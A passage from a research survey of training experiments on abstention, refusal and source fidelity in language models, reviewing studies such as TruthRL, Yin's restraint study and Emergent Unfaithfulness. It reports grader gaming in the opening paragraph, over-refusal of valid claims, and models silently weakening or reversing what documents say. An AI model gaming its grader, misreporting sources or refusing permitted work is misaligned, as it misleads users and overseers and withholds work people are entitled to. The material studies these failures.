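These scores may overstate the improvement, because the same small language model supplied the reward and graded the final test. A model could learn to write steps that score well with this grader, for example by merely repeating what is in the cells. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy respond that faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.03 when they removed the faithfulness reward, but a model that had learned only to score well with the grader would show the same drop. Their better argument is that accuracy on the final answers, which they scored separately,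 also improved, by 0.09 on average. The study had no human graders, no larger general model for comparison and no questions that the table could not answer.

In the encoder study, size had a similar effect after training. Fine-tuned to detect missing answers in SQuAD 2.0, the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 56.8%, 82.2% and 91.1%. The smallest model gained less than two points, which suggests that this kind of fine-tuning does not help much below a certain level of reading ability. The 8-billion-parameter model gained nine points, which roughly halved its errors.

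In OCC-RAG, by contrast, the 1.7-billion-parameter version refuses only 0.3 points more often than the 0.6-billion-parameter one and leads by 1.5 points on ConFiQA, although it is almost three times larger. Its lead is larger on HotpotQA (3.3 points) and TAT-QA (6 points). Size may therefore matter less for refusal than for answering when both models have had the same training, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison is incomplete without the over-abstention rates. A much better test would be to train a 32-billion-parameter model on the same 3.25 million examples, which Savkin and colleagues did not do.

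## Training experiments with control groups

A training experiment removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons between finished models. A researcher makes several copies of one model, trains each copy differently and gives them all the same test. The copies have the same size and pretraining data, so a large difference in how selectively they abstain has to come from the later training.

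### What a control copy adds

The simplest experiment compares a trained copy of a model with the original. This can show that training changed the model's behaviour, but not which part of the training caused the change. A model trained on a thousand grounded questions also learns the prompt layout, the expected response length and phrases such as "I don't know". Any of these could raise its abstention score even if it hasn't learned to judge evidence.

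A placebo copy helps to rule this out. It trains on the same prompts and responses, but in scrambled pairs, so a response that points out missing evidence may follow a prompt whose evidence is complete. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), which trains models on a teacher model's choices, uses a similar shuffle to test whether the gains depend on the teacher's choice for each prompt. If a placebo copy improves as much as the properly trained one, learning to judge evidence can't explain the improvement.

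Two copies of a model can also turn out differently by chance, even with the same training data. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions, therefore counts each trained model as one observation, however many questions it answers, and repeats the training ten times for each condition. Scores varied about four times as much between runs in one of its two small models as in the other (a standard deviation of 0.061 compared with 0.016). The effect looked larger in the more variable model, but the effect's confidence interval there still included zero. The three experiments below report only one result per condition, so differences of a few points between copies deserve little weight, though differences of 50 points are much harder to attribute to chance.

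### Restraint under pressure to act

Yin's study of causal claims, dated October 2026, includes a baseline and a placebo. Each test prompt presents a quantitative claim with a statistical flaw and tells the model to act on the analysis. The prompt does not ask whether the analysis is sound. Yin did not publish the prompts, but an invented example might say that customers with a loyalty card spend twice as much as other customers, and ask for a plan to double sales by giving everyone a card. The data do not support the plan, because customers who already spend a lot may be more likely to sign up. A model passes only if it treats the claim as unsupported. Writing the plan with a disclaimer counts as a failure.

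The study compares four models with 14 billion parameters. The first, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is the baseline. The second, R1-Distill-14B, learned to reason at length by training on DeepSeek-R1's responses but had no specific training in judging evidence. Yin trained the third by SFT on 1,063 example responses and then by 60 steps of GRPO. During GRPO, another language model judged the responses and penalised any rejection of a valid claim. The fourth, a placebo, went through the same two stages, but with the SFT responses shuffled among the prompts.

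| | Baseline | Reasoning distillation | Targeted training | Scrambled placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal when told to act | 25% | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| Correct refusal when asked to evaluate the claim | 75–85% | 60–75% | 100% | 7.5% |
| False refusal of valid claims | 8.9% | 28.5% | 1.1% | 91.1% |

(The ranges in the middle row come from two separate rating sessions.)

The trained copy did not act on any of the flawed claims and rejected only 3 of 281 valid ones, so it did not achieve its score by refusing indiscriminately. The baseline caught the flaw at least three-quarters of the time when asked to evaluate the claim, but went ahead three-quarters of the time when told to act. The model therefore already had most of the ability, and training mainly taught it to use that ability without being asked. This is good evidence that restraint is a behaviour developers can train. It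 also means that the experiment can't show whether training would help a model that is unable to spot the flaw.

General reasoning training did not have the same effect. R1-Distill-14B did worse than the baseline on all three measures. The difference between 10% and 25% is only six responses out of 40, but the model's false refusal rate was also worse, at more than three times the baseline's. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models abstained less than the assistants they came from.

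Different graders produced the placebo's seemingly contradictory results. By an automatic judge's count, the placebo rejected 91.1% of valid claims, but in the rating sessions it correctly refused only 5% of flawed ones. The automatic judge marked 56.2% of the placebo's responses to flawed claims as correct. Scrambled training probably taught the model to write objections that belong to other claims, and a crude judge might accept them. The exact rate of false refusal is therefore uncertain, but the placebo clearly did not learn to judge evidence.

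It was also an imperfect placebo, because only the SFT stage was scrambled. According to Yin's records, the shuffle before GRPO changed none of the 1,063 pairings between prompts and desired behaviours. Because the scrambled training damaged the model, the comparison establishes that correct pairings are necessary but does not measure how much ordinary practice would have helped. *CleanScore*'s experiment includes a copy trained on unrelated instructions, a control that could measure this.

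SFT alone produced the full effect. The checkpoint Yin saved before the RL stage (GRPO) already refused correctly in all 40 rated responses, so RL had nothing left to improve. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether RL helps, but it suggests that training on about a thousand good examples can be enough for tasks like these.

Yin also tested whether the model would come to depend on hints by training another copy on prompts that revealed the criterion for judging the claim. This copy still refused correctly 95–97.5% of the time on prompts without the hint.

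The same training raised correct refusal by 52.5 points at 7 billion parameters, 75 at 14 billion and 73.8 at 32 billion. The intervals for the differences between neighbouring sizes include zero, so these figures do not establish a trend. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 100%, so it could not have gained more.

The evidence comes from a single author's small test, in which each model's 40 rated responses are repeated attempts at only eight task templates. Yin calculated the 95% confidence intervals, 91–100% for the trained copy and 14–40% for the baseline, as if the responses were independent. If every attempt at a template had the same outcome, each model would have eight independent results, and the intervals would widen to about 68–100% and 7–59%. They still would not overlap, so the improvement on these templates is probably real.

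It is much less clear how far this result extends. The training prompts came from the same task families as the test, and Yin did not document checking that no test item appeared in training. The only items explicitly held out were five valid claims, all of which the trained copy accepted. Some of the perfect score could therefore reflect familiarity with the templates. The raters were language models whose versions Yin did not record. They agreed on all 160 responses to the pressure prompts, but two models can make the same mistakes. All the trained copies belong to one model family, Qwen2.5.

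### Paired and mismatched training data

Zhang and colleagues tested source fidelity more directly, using the same kind of paired contexts as in their benchmark. They used GRPO to train four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer when the context was sufficient and to respond "I don't know" when it was not. The main experiments used the asymmetric reward in this table, and a follow-up used the symmetric one.

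| Context and response | Asymmetric reward | Symmetric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, correct answer | +1 | +1 |
| Sufficient, wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| Sufficient, abstains | −1 | −1 |
| Insufficient, any answer | −1 | −1 |
| Insufficient, abstains | +1 | +1 |

An answer to an insufficient context loses a point even if it is true, which discourages answering from memory. The two rewards differ mainly on hard questions. As before, s is the model's estimate of the probability that the context is sufficient, and a is its chance of answering correctly if it is. With the symmetric reward, answering scores better on average than abstaining when s is above 1/(1 + a), the same threshold as in a test that gives credit for proper abstentions. With the asymmetric reward, answering scores sa − (1 − s) on average and abstaining scores (1 − s) − s, so the threshold is 2/(3 + a). For an easy question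 with a at 84%, the thresholds are close, at 54% for the symmetric reward and 52% for the asymmetric one. For a hard question with a at 30%, they are 77% and 61%, so the symmetric reward makes a model less likely to attempt hard questions.

The control copies tested whether the models were learning to detect missing evidence or something easier. In the paired data, every question appeared with both a sufficient and an insufficient context. In the mismatched data, all the sufficient contexts went with one kind of question and all the insufficient ones with the other. A model trained on the mismatched data could therefore earn the reward by recognising the kind of question, without checking whether the context answered it. The next table gives strict paired accuracy in percent, with multi-hop questions before the slash and single-hop questions after it.

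| Model | Untrained | Trained to answer multi-hop, abstain on single-hop | Trained to answer single-hop, abstain on multi-hop | Trained on paired contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0 / 39.5 | 27.4 / 31.5 | 0.0 / 14.7 | 61.0 / 75.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0 / 25.9 | 26.0 / 23.1 | 10.9 / 33.1 | 53.4 / 62.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.9 / 56.6 | 45.5 / 56.3 | 47.3 / 63.8 | 60.5 / 74.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.4 / 26.9 | 14.9 / 19.2 | 13.9 / 31.5 | 43.7 / 50.5 |

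Paired training improved every model by 17 points or more on both kinds of question. Mismatched training sometimes made a model worse. The Llama-3.1-8B copy whose training data included multi-hop questions only with insufficient contexts abstained on 95.6% of answerable multi-hop questions and answered 83.2% of unanswerable single-hop questions. On multi-hop questions, its abstention accuracy was 96.7% and its strict paired accuracy was zero. This copy would have ranked best of the four on a test containing only unanswerable multi-hop questions.

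This is strong evidence that the content of the training matters, because the copies trained on mismatched data went through the same kind of RL with the same rewards. Models don't always take the shortcut of guessing by question type, though. Qwen3-4B improved on multi-hop questions by 13 to 14 points even with mismatched data, perhaps because it already distinguished the contexts fairly well and had less to gain from the shortcut.

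### The proportion of abstention examples

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of training examples that had sufficient contexts. The reward calculation suggests that this share should matter because a model that can't tell sufficient contexts from insufficient ones has to rely on how common each kind was in training. It will learn to answer if most examples were answerable and to abstain if most were not. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with the asymmetric reward, averaged over the benchmark's four question sets.

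| Share of answerable training examples | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% |
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

An even mixture gave the best strict paired accuracy. Training only on answerable questions almost eliminated abstention, even though the prompt told the model to respond "I don't know" when the context was insufficient. A developer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary question-answer pairs could therefore make it fabricate more, even if the data contains no false answers. This result fits Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that RL on checkable answers causes much of the over-answering in released models.

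The symmetric reward led to a similar pattern, but using too few answerable examples did more harm. With 25% answerable examples, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly abstained on 52.3% of the ConFiQA questions with original passages, compared with 11.4% under the asymmetric reward.

Two of the Qwen3-4B runs gave quite different results, although half of the training examples were answerable in both. The copy trained on paired contexts reached 60.5% strict paired accuracy on multi-hop questions, while the copy trained on an even mixture in the experiment on proportions reached 46.4%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The even mixture may have broken up the pairs, or this may be the sort of variation between runs that *CleanScore* measured.

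### A trained 8B model and an untrained 70B model

These experiments also allow a direct comparison between training and size, because the benchmark includes an untrained Llama-3.1-70B. The table compares its results, in percentages, with those of Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on paired contexts.

| Question set | Strict paired: 8B untrained | 8B trained | 70B untrained | Answer accuracy: 8B untrained | 8B trained | 70B untrained |
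|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 30.0 | 61.0 | 50.0 | 73.8 | 76.4 | 82.1 |
| Single-hop | 39.5 | 75.3 | 68.9 | 73.4 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| ConFiQA, original passages | 45.1 | 76.0 | 59.0 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 85.5 |
| ConFiQA, counterfactual passages | 19.1 | 42.4 | 22.5 | 29.6 | 47.0 | 30.3 |

The trained 8B model's strict paired accuracy is 6 to 20 points higher than the 70B model's on all four sets. The 8B copy from the experiment with an even mixture also beats the 70B model on all four, so the lead does not depend on a single training run. On the first three sets, the advantage comes from abstaining when evidence is missing. The trained model answered 18.1% of the multi-hop questions that lacked evidence, compared with 37.2% for the 70B model. But when the evidence was present, the 70B model was right 5.7 points more often.

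The better model for multi-hop questions therefore depends on how often the documents lack the answer. If a correct answer and a proper abstention are equally valuable, and all errors are equally bad, the 70B model is better when fewer than about 23% of the questions are unanswerable, and the trained 8B model is better above that share. If a fabricated answer does more harm than a missed one, as it might in a legal search, the trained model becomes the better choice at a lower share.

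On the counterfactual passages, the trained model gave the passage's answer 47.0% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the 70B model. None of the training passages came from ConFiQA. Penalising answers from memory when the evidence was missing may have taught the model to rely on the passage in other cases too.

The comparison gives the trained 8B model an important advantage over the 70B model, because only the 8B model was trained on data from the benchmark's own pipeline. Its roughly 4,000 training questions came from the same datasets as the multi-hop and single-hop test questions, and Zhang and colleagues removed the evidence in the same way, by swapping a passage or having Qwen3-32B rewrite it. The 8B model could therefore learn the traces that these edits leave, such as a passage on an unrelated subject or an awkward gap where a sentence used to be.

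ConFiQA only partly addresses this objection, because Qwen3-32B rewrote the insufficient passages in ConFiQA too. The mismatched copies also behaved much the same on ConFiQA as on the single-hop set. The 8B copy that had learned to answer single-hop questions over-answered 83.2% of the time on both the single-hop questions and ConFiQA's original passages.

Errors in the training data may have limited the trained model's performance. The two students who checked the test set rejected 23.8% of the single-hop rewrites because the passage still supported an answer, but nobody checked the rewrites used in training. If those had a similar error rate, the reward often penalized the model for answering questions it should have answered.

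After training, the 8B model's strict paired accuracy averaged 63.7% over the four sets. An untrained Qwen3.5-9B with thinking scored 64.4%, so a developer could have reached the same level by choosing a different small model. After paired training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 47.8%, Llama-3.2-3B 57.6% and Qwen3-4B 62.5%. Llama-3.2-3B thus also overtook the untrained 70B model (50.1%), and Qwen3-1.7B came close. Zhang and colleagues did not train the 70B model, so it is unknown how much the same training would have improved it.

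### Stability across prompts

A habit learned through training should depend less on the prompt's wording than one that comes from instructions. *From Evidence to Judgment*, the study of conflicting evidence, tested this by fine-tuning four models to write a structured trace before each response. In the trace, the model judges whether each retrieved document supports an answer and classifies any conflict between the documents. It then writes either an answer with citations or a fixed refusal phrase. The researchers trained the models with SFT on about 900 examples and tested each model with and without its adapter on 736 others, 128 of them unanswerable.

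They used three prompts for both versions. The longest, at 1,965 words, described the whole procedure and stated the refusal rule. The shortest had 40 words and did not mention the trace. The next table gives each model's F1 for refusal.

| Model | Untrained, long prompt | Untrained, short prompt | Trained, long prompt | Trained, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 0.031 | 0.911 | 0.881 |
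| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.367 | 0.015 | 0.905 | 0.911 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255 | 0.015 | 0.926 | 0.934 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.826 | 0.839 |

The untrained models almost never refused with the short prompt, and they were unreliable even with the long one. The trained models' scores varied by no more than 0.034 across the three prompts on any measure, which is within the study's margin of error. However, the training data used the same three prompts. The trained models therefore no longer need the full instructions, but they may respond differently to a prompt they weren't trained on.

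Training also made the refusals more selective. With the long prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B refused 63.3% of the unanswerable questions but also 29.5% of the answerable ones with documents from the web. After training, it refused 96.1% and 3.3%, respectively. The other three models had fewer false refusals than Qwen2.5-7B before training, and for two of them the rate rose slightly. Mistral-7B's false refusals, for example, rose from 2.2% to 8.3%, while its correct refusals rose from 24.2% to 100%.

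The researchers also tried two more elaborate prompting methods on the untrained 7B and 8B models. Asking for reading notes on each document produced no correct refusals. Providing worked examples of step-by-step reasoning produced 32 to 85 out of 128, depending on the model. Instructions and examples can produce some restraint without training, but much less reliably than training does.

A further control trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the training examples with the traces removed from the responses. With the short prompt, these models reached refusal F1 scores of 0.796 and 0.743, compared with 0.934 and 0.881 for the models trained with traces. Most of the improvement over the untrained models therefore came from learning when to answer and when to refuse, and the traces added a further 0.14. Other differences might explain part of that 0.14, because the models trained with traces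 also had 27 or 48 more source examples and were trained on each stage of the task separately.

A model in this study could also have learned to recognise the source of a question instead of judging the evidence, a shortcut similar to the one in Zhang and colleagues' mismatched copies. The unanswerable questions in both the training data and the test came from one existing resource, Trust-Align, while the answerable test questions came from elsewhere. Trust-Align's documents also kept their own web address format, which a model could have used to identify them.

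The researchers report some evidence against this explanation. The answerable questions that the trained models wrongly refused usually had less support in their documents than the questions they answered. The models' judgements of individual documents also matched the reference labels 74–87% of the time in every part of the benchmark. The models were therefore responding at least partly to the evidence, but a fairer test of refusal would also include answerable questions from Trust-Align.

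### Effects on correct answers

Refusal improved much more consistently than recall of correct answers. *From Evidence to Judgment* measured recall on the 487 questions that had a single known answer, counting a response only if it gave that answer as its own conclusion. Training raised this score in 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, about what chance would produce (p = 0.77). With the long prompt, all four models improved, by 0.02 to 0.13. With the short prompt, three of the four got worse, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.757 to 0.686. New false refusals can account for only part of that drop, because the trained model refused only about 3% of the answerable questions.

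Yin found a similar separation on tasks with a definite answer. The trained model declared the information insufficient 58 percentage points more often than the baseline, but the share of problems it solved fell by 2 points. The two rating sessions agreed on only 100 of 150 such responses, so the size of the 58-point increase is uncertain.

Yin also looked for responses that recalculated a figure or compared numbers before reaching a verdict, and found almost none from any of the four models, including the trained one. The trained model's refusals did name the specific flaw in each claim. But a model can learn to recognise a familiar type of flaw without learning to test an unfamiliar argument, which is another reason to be cautious about how well the behaviour would generalise.

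Zhang and colleagues found a better effect on competence. Paired training raised Llama-3.1-8B's answer accuracy by 2.6 points on multi-hop questions and 12.9 points on single-hop ones, although the model abstained slightly more often on both. Their reward function may explain the difference, because it rewards correct answers as well as abstentions, so the model also practises finding answers. The training had little effect on most general tests, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on a mathematics test rose from 33.4% to 38.0%, and Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 34.9% to 31.0%.

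The best-matched comparison of model sizes is between the two Qwen2.5 models in *From Evidence to Judgment*, which were trained on the same mixture of examples. With the long prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.911 for refusal and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.905. The larger model scored higher for recall of the correct answer, with 0.749 compared to 0.687.

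## How data and rewards strengthen or weaken fidelity

Fine-tuning can make a model more or less willing to fabricate, depending on which responses the training examples contain and which ones earn a reward. A developer trying to improve a model's accuracy or safety can therefore accidentally make it less faithful to its sources.

### Examples that go beyond what the model knows

Schulman argued that a model learns to fabricate when it imitates answers it does not know, and experiments by Kang and colleagues supported this claim. In related work, Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models fabricated more after learning new facts during fine-tuning.

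A later study shows how much the harm depends on whether the model has documents. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, with the abstention figures calculated from the other two.

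| Training | With documents: correct / wrong / abstains | Without documents: correct / wrong / abstains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 |
| SFT on correct answers | 41.1 / 58.9 / 0.0 | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels (R-Tuning) | 40.1 / 48.8 / 11.1 | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 |
| RL, three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |

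SFT on correct answers eliminated abstention in both settings. Without documents, it raised wrong answers by 22 points and lowered correct ones. With documents, wrong answers rose by less than five points and correct ones rose slightly. Schulman's argument predicts this difference, because a document gives the model a visible source for the answer. Another cause may have contributed. Training on bare answers may have made the model less likely to work through a problem, since SFT also cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.0% to 16.3%.

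One remedy is to find out what a particular model knows and train it to abstain on everything else. Li and colleagues describe the Idk benchmark, which samples several responses to each question and counts the question as known if enough are correct. *R-Tuning* and *Alignment for Honesty*, two early training methods, apply the same principle. *Alignment for Honesty* counts a response as honest only when the model correctly answers a question it knows or abstains on one it doesn't.

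It is hard to decide when a model "knows" an answer. For their version of R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each question and labelled the question unknown only if all 256 were wrong. This test is very lenient, because a model with a 1% chance of answering correctly has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, chance of at least one success in 256 tries. The question then usually counts as known, and the model learns to answer it. This may be why the R-Tuning copy of Llama still gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions with documents.

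The same labels made another model abstain far too often. Without documents, the R-Tuning copy of Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 79% of questions, and its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. The original R-Tuning method might do better than this reimplementation, but the results suggest that a fixed labelling rule can affect two models of similar size quite differently.

### Right-or-wrong and three-valued rewards

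RL does not need such labels, because the model's own successes and failures can determine when it should abstain. Wei and colleagues compared two rewards that both give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The right-or-wrong reward also gives −1 for an abstention, while TruthRL's three-valued reward gives 0.

If a model is 30% sure of an answer, its expected reward for answering is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 under both schemes. Abstaining earns −1 under the right-or-wrong reward, so the model does better by guessing, but it earns 0 under the three-valued reward, so the model does better by abstaining. In general, the three-valued reward favours answering only when the model is more than 50% sure.

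GRPO applies these rewards by comparing responses to the same question. Suppose that a model writes eight responses, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two abstain. After GRPO's adjustment, the scores are:

| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Abstains | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages abstentions as strongly as wrong answers. The three-valued reward encourages abstentions here because wrong answers outnumber correct ones. If the model improved until most of its answers were correct, an abstention would score below average and training would discourage it. The incentive to abstain therefore changes as the model improves, whereas a fixed label does not. When Wei and colleagues added a bonus for abstaining on questions they had labelled unknown before training, the results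 got slightly worse, which they attribute to labels that no longer matched which questions the model could answer.

When the model was given documents, the right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers but removed almost all abstentions. TruthRL's three-valued reward produced 7.8 percentage points fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong reward, but also 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. When the TruthRL model did answer, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward and 41% for the untrained model.

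Abstention accounted for only part of the gains. On CRAG questions that name the candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger, training raised correct answers from about 50% to 69%, while abstentions rose by only four points. On a set of difficult questions that almost none of the compared methods answered correctly, the TruthRL copy abstained on 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly.

However, this is evidence about truthfulness more than source fidelity, because the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, not on whether the retrieved documents support it. A model gets +1 for answering correctly from memory, even if the documents don't contain the answer, and −1 for faithfully repeating a document's error. The rewards in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments are closer to a grounded version of TruthRL, because they penalise any answer given when the context is insufficient,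 even a true one. Unlike TruthRL, they require someone to know whether each context is sufficient.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning and unanswerable problems

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards is a common way to train models to reason about mathematics. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports that this training can reduce refusal rates by more than 80% on problems that lack necessary information.

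OpenAI's o3-mini created the unanswerable problems by editing competition problems. In one original problem, consecutive positive integers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has more than one answer, because erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 gives the same average. A model trained by ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. This resembles a failure of source fidelity, since the model added a condition that was not in its prompt.

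Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The reward was 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. This is the *Alignment for Honesty* formula, except that k indicates whether the problem has an answer. The table compares ordinary RL (before the arrow) with RL on the mixture (after it). The first two columns show refusal rates on unanswerable problems, and the last two show accuracy on answerable ones.

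| Model | Edited competition problems | Human-labelled word problems | GSM8K | AMC 2023 competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The comparison is well controlled because both copies of each model were trained with RL on problems from the same source, and every training question included an instruction to respond "I don't know" if the model didn't know. When trained without unanswerable examples, the three larger models almost always ignored that instruction. Zhang and colleagues found the same when they trained Llama-3.1-8B only on answerable grounded questions, so the effect is not specific to mathematics or to one RL algorithm.

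When few problems are unanswerable, a model gains little from refusing indiscriminately. If 10% are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, refusing earns an average reward of 0.1, while answering earns 0.9 times its accuracy on the answerable problems. Answering therefore earns a higher reward on any kind of problem where that accuracy exceeds about 11%. A model that is fairly good at the answerable problems benefits from refusing only if it can detect when information is missing. On the hardest problems, refusing without checking could earn more than answering.

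The smallest model barely learned to refuse, although its mathematics scores were close to those of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. It may have written "I don't know" too rarely for RL to reinforce that answer. It also lost 10 points on the AMC competition, and refusals are unlikely to explain the drop because it made so few. Chance may account for some of it, since the test had only 40 problems.

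The study provides less evidence about over-abstention. It reports accuracy on answerable problems but not how many of the failures were refusals. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions rose from 9% to 99%, but the test included no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to refuse every question outside mathematics would get the same score. The training data also had flaws. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits, only 87% were correct, so some of the supposedly unanswerable problems may have had answers.

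### Models that change what a source says

The rewards discussed so far affect whether a model answers. Training can also affect whether it accurately reports a clear answer in a document when it believes that answer is false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful and harmless, makes them silently alter such claims.

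The dataset has 940 pairs of documents. Each pair uses one template, about 264 words long, that presents a claim as the conclusion of a large research study. The confirming version contains a claim that models generally accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs, and the opposing version contains a conflicting claim, such as that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. Models are instructed to summarise the document in one sentence.

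A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim as the document states it, even if a separate note adds that the claim is wrong. It counts as unfaithful if it weakens the claim, reports the opposite, or calls the claim false in the summary itself. Refusing the task also counts as unfaithful. The main measure, FaithGap, is the share of faithful summaries for confirming documents minus the share for opposing ones.

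Because the wording around the claim is identical, poor summarising ability should affect both versions. The dataset also includes contested topics, such as immigration policy and the nature of consciousness, on which the researchers expected models to have no firm belief. The gap on these topics was within four points of zero for all 22 model versions, which supports the explanation that models alter claims they disbelieve. A language model graded the summaries for faithfulness, and its grades matched the majority judgement of five human annotators in all 100 cases they checked.

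| Model | Faithful to confirming sources | Faithful to opposing sources | FaithGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 |

Some of these failures are harder to notice than others. When a document claimed that radiation causes immediate death at any dose, GPT-4o reported that the study had found evidence refuting the claim, even when instructed to report only what the document stated. A reader would have no sign of the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused to summarise 19.4% of the opposing documents, and these refusals make up more than half of its unfaithful responses. They don't help someone who needs a summary, but they don't mislead anyone about the source.

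The original instruction also did not specify whether the model should correct errors. When Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document stated, GPT-4o's faithfulness to opposing sources rose to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3's to 97.0%. Much of the gap for these two models therefore came from how they interpreted an ambiguous instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only to 75.5%, and four of the 15 models tested became less faithful.

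The controlled documents probably exaggerate how often models commit the most serious failure, reversing a claim without warning. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 health misinformation posts from Reddit. With the ordinary instruction, 37–46% of the summaries were unfaithful, mostly because they weakened the claim. Only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those where the model reasoned first, reversed the claim without warning.

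### Whether training causes the changes

These comparisons between finished models can't establish the cause. Better evidence comes from the copies of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 that their developers released after each stage of post-training. The next table shows how often each copy faithfully summarised an opposing document. The rates for confirming documents stayed between 95.9% and 99.3%.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After final RL stage |
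|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 89.6% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 92.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 94.3% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 86.6% | 71.9% | 75.9% |

The drops of 7 to 27 points during DPO are strong evidence that this stage caused much of the problem, because each model's size and pretraining stayed the same. On topics such as health misinformation and social stereotypes, the share of Tülu 3 70B's summaries that said the opposite of the source also rose, from 6.2% after SFT to 46.9% after DPO. Size mattered mainly in combination with this training. The 70B Tülu model was slightly more faithful than the 8B one after SFT but less faithful after DPO.

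SFT's contribution is less clear. Zahraei and colleagues say that SFT introduces a modest gap, but they did not measure the gap in the base models, so some of it could have existed before SFT. They also acknowledge that training on the same preferences with another method might have had the same effect as DPO.

Their most direct test of *alignment* as the cause gives a much weaker result. They ran the Tülu 3 training process on Llama-3.1-8B twice, once with all the data and once without examples in which the assistant refused, gave warnings or otherwise acted cautiously. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. The table shows the FaithGap in percentage points.

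| Topics | SFT: all data | SFT: safety data removed | DPO: all data | DPO: safety data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and social bias | 17.1 | 14.9 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics | 10.0 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Contested | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data lowered the DPO model's score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4, so the filter worked fairly well. Yet 93% of the overall gap remained, as did 81% of the gap on safety topics. DPO added 11.5 points to the gap without the safety data and 12.1 points with it. Safety training probably contributes on sensitive topics, but most of the effect must come from something else in the post-training data or from the model's existing beliefs. With one run per condition, differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

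Rewards may weaken fidelity by favouring true statements in general. Zahraei and colleagues scored matched pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses with the Tülu 3 reward model, a network trained to predict which response people would prefer. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested topics and 78.6% on safety topics, but in only 23.1% of pairs on simple false facts, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. Training with such a reward would encourage a model to correct its source even when nothing harmful is at stake, which fits the gap on facts and mathematics. However, a second analysis on safety topics, using real model outputs, found no clear preference either way.

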